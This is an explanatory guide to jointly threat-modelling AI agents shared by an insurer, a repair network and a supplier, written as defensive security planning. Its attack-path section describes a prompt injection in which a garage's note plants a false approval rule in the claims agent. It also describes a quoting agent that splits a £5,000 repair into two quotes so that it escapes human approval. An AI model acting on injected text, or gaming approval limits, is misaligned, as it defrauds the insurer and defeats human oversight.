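The repair network fears losing the contract, and good facilitation won't remove that fear. Each company therefore sends its worries to the facilitator in writing beforehand, and the facilitator puts them to the group as questions. With only three companies, the insurer can probably still guess who asked what. The repair network is better protected by its own official's right to refuse to connect.

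### From three drawings to one

Each company draws the parts of its system that connect to another company's, plus one step behind them. *Securing Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, recommends mapping an agent's workflow to find where an attacker could exploit it. The companies do this by following one claim from the driver's report to the garage's payment. The repair network leaves out how it ranks its garages, because no message to the insurer depends on that.

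The facilitator sends everyone the same symbols and a blank table in advance. One of the Dutch participants Verreydt and colleagues interviewed warned that teams can spend a long time discussing the form of the exercise before they start. The table comes from MAESTRO's *Quickstart*, a 30-minute version of the playbook based on OWASP's guide. For each crossing, the table records where the data comes from, where it goes, what it contains and which controls already exist.

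At the first meeting, the facilitator shows a deliberately incomplete diagram because people enjoy correcting one. The insurer's engineer starts telling the story of a claim, and the others take over when the claim reaches their systems. Douglen recommends both techniques for groups that would otherwise stay silent.

The insurer's engineer mentions that the claims agent remembers how reliable each garage has been. The facilitator asks where it keeps those memories. The supplier's engineer explains that both agents use one memory store, which neither customer had drawn. The store separates customers by a label on each record.

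The merged diagram has seven crossings. Square brackets mark outside parties, round brackets mark agents, equals signs mark stores, and dotted lines mark trust boundaries.

```
      [ Garages ]
           |  1. notes and photographs
...........|...................................................
           v                           :
  ( Quoting agent ) <---- 4. token ----:----> = Job records =
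           |    ^                      :      (repair network)
  3. quote |    |  2. repair request   :
...........|....|......................:
           v    |                      :
  ( Claims agent )  <---- 5. token ----:----> = Claims, payments =

:      (insurer)

:
  ( Both agents )   <--- 6. memories --:----> = Memory store =

:      (supplier)

:
  ( Both agents )   <--- 7. prompts ---:----> [ Model provider ]
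```

### The assumption list

The team fills in the assumption list one crossing at a time. Following Douglen's rule, they keep asking until they have either an answer or a documented assumption, which somebody then has to validate and monitor. For the quote, the facilitator asks the insurer what it expects the repair network to have done with the garage's notes, then asks the repair network what it expects the insurer to do with the explanation. These four rows cover the most dangerous crossings.

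| Crossing | What one side relies on | What the other side relies on | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Quote | The insurer relies on the repair network to remove any instructions from garages' notes. | The repair network relies on the insurer to treat the explanation as a comment, never as a rule. | Nobody has checked. |
| 5. Token for claims and payments | The insurer relies on the supplier to report an intruder within an hour. | The supplier relies on the insurer to revoke the token at any time of day. | The insurer revoked a test token at night, and the next request failed. Nobody has checked the reporting. |
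| 6. Memories | Both customers rely on the supplier to keep their agents' memories apart. | The supplier relies on its customers to keep secrets out of the agents' memories. | The supplier says the label works. Nobody has tested it. |
| 7. Prompts | Both customers rely on the supplier to announce a new model before using it. | The supplier relies on the model provider's notices. | The supplier produced its contract, which covers new models but not small updates. |

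In the first row, each company expects the other to deal with a malicious note. The claims agent reads the explanation as ordinary text and can save parts of it.

The supplier won't explain how the label on each memory works because it thinks the details would help an attacker. The customers don't need the design if they can see a test, so they ask the supplier to try reading one dummy customer's memories from another's account. Any partner may keep a detail private, but the others will then trust it with less. Until the test is done, the customers plan as though the separation might fail, and the insurer keeps anything the repair network shouldn't see out of its agent's memory.

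The model provider is harder to deal with because it isn't there to answer questions. Dempsey and colleagues ask planners to consider whether a partner's connections to other organisations increase the risk. Only the supplier has a contract with the provider, so the supplier takes responsibility for the last row and has two weeks to find out how it would learn of a small update. If the provider doesn't reply, the team will assume that updates arrive unannounced and will repeat a few tests every month.

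### Looking for threats at each crossing

By the second meeting, each company has listed threats on its own. One of the Dutch participants found that the time STRIDE takes grows very quickly with the number of data flows, so the team spends ten minutes on each crossing and starts with those that can move money.

For each crossing, the facilitator asks about the six STRIDE threat types, then adds questions prompted by past incidents. What is the most harmful action this message could trigger? Could a stranger have written part of it? What might the agent try if it got stuck? Which tokens would still work after a shutdown?

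Douglen also suggests writing down what a user wants from a feature and what must not happen along the way. The insurer's claims manager, who has no security training, takes a minute to write that the insurer wants a quote so that it can pay for a repair, without the quote changing the rules for paying. A quote that changes those rules is the most expensive threat of the session.

Some threats need only a quick fix. The quoting agent needs only details of the car and the damage, but the repair request also includes the driver's full claims history, so the insurer removes the history. The agent also reads any text in a photograph, so a filter that checks only the notes would miss instructions on a sheet of paper propped against the bumper.

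The team records each threat in a sentence or two, covering who would cause it, how, and what would follow. It then puts a number on the diagram where the threat arises, as in the UK Government Cyber Unit's *Secure by Design Example Threat Model*. That example models an invented department's grants service and has 14 numbered threats, few enough to read.

### Three attack paths

Each company's list contains paths that stop at its own boundary. The repair network wrote that a garage's note could reach the insurer unchanged, but recorded no harm to itself. The insurer wrote that its agent might save a false rule, but couldn't think how one would arrive. The facilitator looks for pairs like this, in which a path that one company recorded as harmless to itself could explain how a threat reaches another.

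*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a similar case. A help-desk agent passes a contaminated summary to a billing agent, but anyone testing either agent alone would see only routine tickets or refunds.

The team can use *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent systems, to judge whether a path is complete. According to the review, security depends on how an attacker's influence crosses between parties, what data and powers it can still reach, whether a defence can close the path, and whether a test confirms the effect on the whole system. The team therefore follows each path through to a loss.

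The false approval rule begins with a dishonest chain of garages.

1. One of the garages writes in a job note that the insurer has inspected the chain and no longer needs photographs from it.
2. The quoting agent repeats this in the explanation of its quote.
3. The claims agent saves it as a rule about the chain.
4. Over the next three months, the garages add about £1,000 of invented work to each of 400 quotes, keeping every quote below £3,000.
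5. The claims agent approves the quotes without photographs, and the insurer loses £400,000.

The leaked limit involves no attacker.

1. The claims agent saves a memory that quotes of up to £3,000 don't need a person's approval.
2. The supplier's label fails, and the quoting agent finds this memory when it searches for advice on pricing.
3. The quoting agent's instructions are to get repairs approved quickly, so it splits a £5,000 repair into two quotes of £2,500.
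4. The claims agent approves both, and the insurer pays for expensive repairs that none of its staff have reviewed.

The stolen tokens do most of their damage to people outside the agreement.

1. A thief breaks into the supplier's platform and copies both customers' tokens.
2. The thief tries the insurer's token first. The insurer notices and revokes it.
3. The insurer tells the supplier, but nobody tells the repair network, whose token still works.
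4. The thief uses that token to read the job records, which list the cars that will stand overnight at each garage.
5. A gang breaks into the garages and steals the cars.

The insurer's own model of the token theft ended at the second step, with the danger apparently over.

### When the ratings disagree

The team makes a first rating using what Douglen calls "sorry points". Each company rates how sorry it would be if a path happened, using T-shirt sizes from small to extra large. The insurer rates the false approval rule extra large, the repair network rates it small and the supplier rates it medium.

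The team records the highest rating, rather than an average, and the name of the company that gave it. Ratings may differ because the companies disagree about the facts, such as how easily the quoting agent would repeat a garage's claim, and a test can help settle that. The companies may also agree on the facts but stand to lose different amounts. The repair network loses hardly anything when the insurer overpays a garage, so its "small" is an honest answer.

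### One path in numbers

The insurer wants the repair network to buy a filter for garages' notes, so the team estimates what the false approval rule would cost with and without the filter. All the figures are illustrative. The companies assume harmful text enters the repair network 0.2 times a year. They put the chance that the quoting agent passes it on at 0.3, and the chance that the claims agent then acts on it at 0.5.

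Multiplying the three gives 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 incidents a year. At £400,000 per incident, the expected loss is £12,000 a year. The filter costs £5,000 a year and reduces the 0.3 to 0.05.

| Case | Text enters, per year | Quoting agent passes it on | Claims agent acts on it | Incidents per year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03 | £12,000 |
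| Filter | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.005 | £2,000 |
| Same model, no filter | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.054 | £21,600 |
| Same model, filter | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.009 | £3,600 |

The last two rows matter because any text that reaches the claims agent has already fooled the quoting agent. If both agents run on the same model, the same wording will probably work again, so the team raises the 0.5 to 0.9. Reid and colleagues expect that partners' agents will often share a model by accident, and note that a company can't see which model its partner uses unless their agreement requires disclosure. Here the supplier knows that both agents currently use the same model.

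Moving one agent to a different model would save £9,600 a year without the filter but only £1,600 with it, so the switch wouldn't be worth much trouble once the filter is in place.

### Who pays for the filter

With different models, the filter saves £10,000 a year for £5,000. But the insurer gets the £10,000, while the repair network would pay the £5,000 and have to deal with garages complaining about rejected notes. If each company looked only at its own accounts, nobody would buy the filter.

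The insurer therefore has to contribute. A yearly payment between £5,000 and £10,000 leaves both companies better off. The insurer could also act without an agreement by paying its own staff to approve every rule the claims agent saves, at an invented cost of £9,000 a year. If that worked as well as the filter, the insurer wouldn't offer the repair network more than £9,000.

They settle on £6,000. The insurer makes the payment depend on the filter's test results, because the repair network otherwise has little reason to keep the filter working.

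The contract could instead make the repair network liable for losses caused by garages' notes. The network would then have a reason to buy the filter itself, but a company of its size might be unable to pay £400,000, and it would probably charge more for its quotes. The supplier might be able to solve the problem more cheaply by building one filter and offering it to all its customers.

### Why the estimate is rough

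Nobody knows how often harmful text will enter the repair network. Reid and colleagues note that data on real agent failures is still scarce, partly because companies protect their reputations and the available databases mostly record harms that have become public. One of the Dutch participants doubted that even a proper method for rating risks would help much, because teams "would still be guessing".

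Published experiments don't supply the other probabilities either. *SoK* cautions that a weakness found in a benchmark isn't necessarily common in deployed systems. Paul and Nandy say in their paper, but not in their slides, that they tried 50 malicious texts for each route of attack, rewrote the ones that failed, and reported the highest success rate among three models that are now old. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it tends to overstate how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

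Multiplying the three probabilities compounds their errors. If each could be as low as half the team's figure or as high as double, the expected loss could be anywhere from £1,500 to £96,000.

The two agents' figures can also be combined differently. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) scores a model's weakness at each step of an attack and proposes taking the lowest score in the chain instead of multiplying. For the two agents here, this gives 0.3 instead of 0.15 and doubles the expected loss to £24,000. Taking the lowest score amounts to assuming that every text that fools the quoting agent also fools the claims agent, so it is an extreme version of the same-model case.

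The filter may also give less protection than it seems to, because the texts that get past it are likely to be the most skilfully written, and those may also work better on the claims agent.

Still, the team can make this decision without an accurate estimate. The filter removes five sixths of the expected loss, so it pays for itself whenever the unfiltered loss is more than £6,000 a year. The participants find it easier to agree that the loss is probably above £6,000 than that it is £12,000.

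An average also doesn't show how much a single bad year could cost. The insurer can absorb a £400,000 loss, but a smaller company might reasonably pay for protection that costs more than the average loss it prevents.

### Owners and deadlines

Following the MAESTRO guide, the team chooses one control to prevent each serious threat and one to detect it. The team also records who will put these controls in place and by what date. The Government Cyber Unit's register has no column for either, but the Dutch interviews suggest that people drop tasks that have no named person or deadline.

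| Attack path | Preventive control | Detective control | Owners and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval rule | Filter garages' notes and any text in photographs | Report garages whose average quote rises sharply | Repair network's engineer for the filter, week 5. Insurer's claims manager for the report, week 6. |
| Leaked limit | Keep the limit in software that neither agent can read, and apply it to the whole claim | List claims with more than one quote | Insurer's engineer, week 5 |
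| Stolen tokens | Revoke both tokens if either customer raises an alarm | Alert the supplier when a token reads an unusual number of records | Supplier's security officer, week 6 |

The team prefers quick fixes where they are good enough. The Government Cyber Unit's example has two controls against someone changing the bank account that receives a grant. A check that each account matches the applicant takes several months to build, while requiring people to ask a member of staff to change their bank details, instead of doing it online, takes several days.

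None of the three organisations wants to own the risk that the gang steals cars from a garage. The cars' owners would lose their transport and perhaps their belongings. The supplier thinks the garages should guard the cars better, the repair network thinks the supplier should guard the token, and the insurer will pay for the cars but not for anything else.

The facilitator won't let the group record this risk as "accepted", because nobody present can accept it on behalf of the car owners. The companies have to remove its cause or refuse the connection. They find that the quoting agent never needs a car's overnight location, so the repair network narrows the token's permissions to exclude it. Reid and colleagues suggest going further by giving agents placeholders for personal details and having separate software fill in the real values. That would keep the owners' names and addresses out of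 the agents' memories.

The team also decides who can cut the connection in an emergency. In Dempsey and colleagues' procedure, the system's owner makes that decision, or a deputy can make it under written criteria if the owner is away. Whoever cuts the connection phones the partner's emergency contact straight away, gets confirmation and explains in writing afterwards. Dempsey and colleagues advise companies to consult their lawyers about liability and evidence well before any emergency.

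### Joint tests

The supplier sets up copies of both agents with invented claims, and the team first confirms that the test machines can't reach the internet. The companies agree on the pass marks before anyone sees a result.

For the main test, an outside tester writes 60 malicious job notes and runs them through the filter and the quoting agent. The companies will accept no more than three reaching the claims agent. Four reach it, so the filter fails.

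Four out of 60 is 6.7%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. With the other figures unchanged, the expected loss would be between £800 and £6,400 a year. To be about 95% confident that the filter stops at least 95% of notes like these, the team would need 60 trials with none getting through.

The repair network adjusts the filter, and the tester writes 60 new notes. This time one gets through.

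Reid and colleagues recommend testing ordinary faults as well as attacks, so the team delays some quotes, corrupts others and switches off the quoting agent halfway through a claim. When a reply is late, the claims agent sends the request again and receives two quotes for the same repair, both of which it would have approved. Nobody had listed this threat, and the insurer fixes it by allowing only one open quote per claim.

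Another test checks the records. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct a completed piece of work and measuring how long they take and how much they get right. One reviewer from each company gets the claim number of a test fraud and has to find the garage's original note. They take two hours, mostly because the supplier's log uses a different number for the same claim, so the supplier adds the claim number to its log.

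The supplier also runs the memory test with two dummy customers, and neither can read the other's records. The team adds the date and the number of attempts to the assumption list.

### The decision to connect, delay or refuse

The three officials receive the diagram, the assumption list, the attack paths and the test results. Each official decides separately, so a large partner can't outvote a small one. Under Dempsey and colleagues' procedure, an official who rejects the agreements can propose solutions or set further requirements, with a timeline. The team resubmits the agreements when it has met the requirements.

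In this case, the officials agree to connect only if all of the following hold:

- Somebody has checked every assumption that protects money, personal data or people outside the agreement.
- Every serious attack path has a working control on it.
- A named person has accepted each remaining risk, and that person's company would bear the loss.
- Each company can cut the connection and revoke the tokens at any hour.

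The officials should delay if a condition isn't met but somebody can meet it by a known date. They should refuse if a partner won't let anyone check an important assumption, or if nobody can remove a remaining risk to outsiders.

The insurer's official finds two gaps. Nobody has tested whether the supplier would report an intruder within an hour, and the supplier still doesn't know how it would learn of a small update to the model. The official delays full connection for a month.

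The claims manager objects that the launch date is already public. The compromise lets the agents exchange quotes from week 8 but requires a person at the insurer to approve every payment. Reid and colleagues observe that risk assessors struggle to sign off on an agent because nobody can list everything it might do, and that companies usually respond by restricting its actions. The restriction here takes up staff time, which gives the insurer a reason to finish the remaining checks.

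Having reviewers approve every payment isn't a perfect safeguard, because a tired reviewer with 200 quotes to get through may approve nearly all of them. The insurer therefore adds a few false quotes to the queue each week and counts how many the reviewers catch.

### What reopens the model

All the Dutch participants agreed that teams should revisit their threat models, but the teams rarely did. The companies therefore write the triggers for revisiting their threat model into their contract and limit how much work each trigger causes.

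| Change | Who tells the others | What the team repeats |
|---|---|---|
| A different model behind either agent | Supplier, before the change | The malicious notes test, and the estimate if both agents now share a model |
| A higher limit for automatic approval | Insurer, before the change | The ratings for the false approval rule and the leaked limit |
| A new tool or permission for an agent | The company that adds it, before the change | The threats at every crossing the agent uses |
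| A new kind of outsider who can write notes, such as a towing company | Repair network, before the change | The threats at the first crossing, and the filter test |
| An incident or near miss at any of the companies | The company affected, the same day | Every attack path that shares a step with it |
| Six months with no other trigger | The facilitator | A 30-minute check of the diagram and the assumption list |

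Dempsey and colleagues recommend giving written notice of planned changes. If a connection has been off for several months, they want each company to reassess its own system before reconnecting, since staff, software and permissions may all have changed.

The insurer's limit is the easiest trigger to miss. Raising it increases what a dishonest garage can take with each quote, but a manager who raises it from £3,000 to £10,000 to clear a backlog may see this as a business decision with no bearing on security. The software that stores the limit therefore sends the other companies a notice, without the amount, whenever someone raises it.

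### A version for small organisations

A garage with eight staff can't spend seven weeks on this. The UK Home Office's *Threat modelling* advises teams to work "little and often", starting with new features and changes to the design. It adds that they don't need a security expert and that trying to build a perfect model is often counterproductive.

The MAESTRO guide's quick version allows five minutes each for the purpose of the system, its layers, its trust boundaries and the controls, and ten for the threats. It promises 10 to 15 threats, which leaves less than a minute for each. Two small companies would probably do better to look at one or two threats properly. They could use an hour-long call like this:

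1. For ten minutes, they follow one job from start to finish and draw every point where information passes between the companies.
2. For five minutes, they choose the crossing that could cost the most money or expose the most personal data.
3. For 15 minutes, each company says what it relies on the other to do at that crossing, and they write down the answers.
4. For 15 minutes, they imagine that a thief wrote the message and follow it until somebody loses something.
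5. For the last 15 minutes, they choose one fix and one test, put a name and a date beside each, and exchange phone numbers for emergencies.

The supplier probably won't join the call, because it may have thousands of customers the garage's size. The garage can still ask in writing which tokens the supplier holds, how to revoke them and whether the supplier will announce a new model. If the supplier doesn't answer, the garage can reduce the agent's access.

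Without an expert to judge the subtler risks, small companies should begin with strict limits. The agent can draft quotes and look up parts, but a person sends every payment and phones the other company about any change of bank details. A garage that handles 20 quotes a week can manage this easily, and it can loosen the limits one at a time as it learns how the agent behaves.
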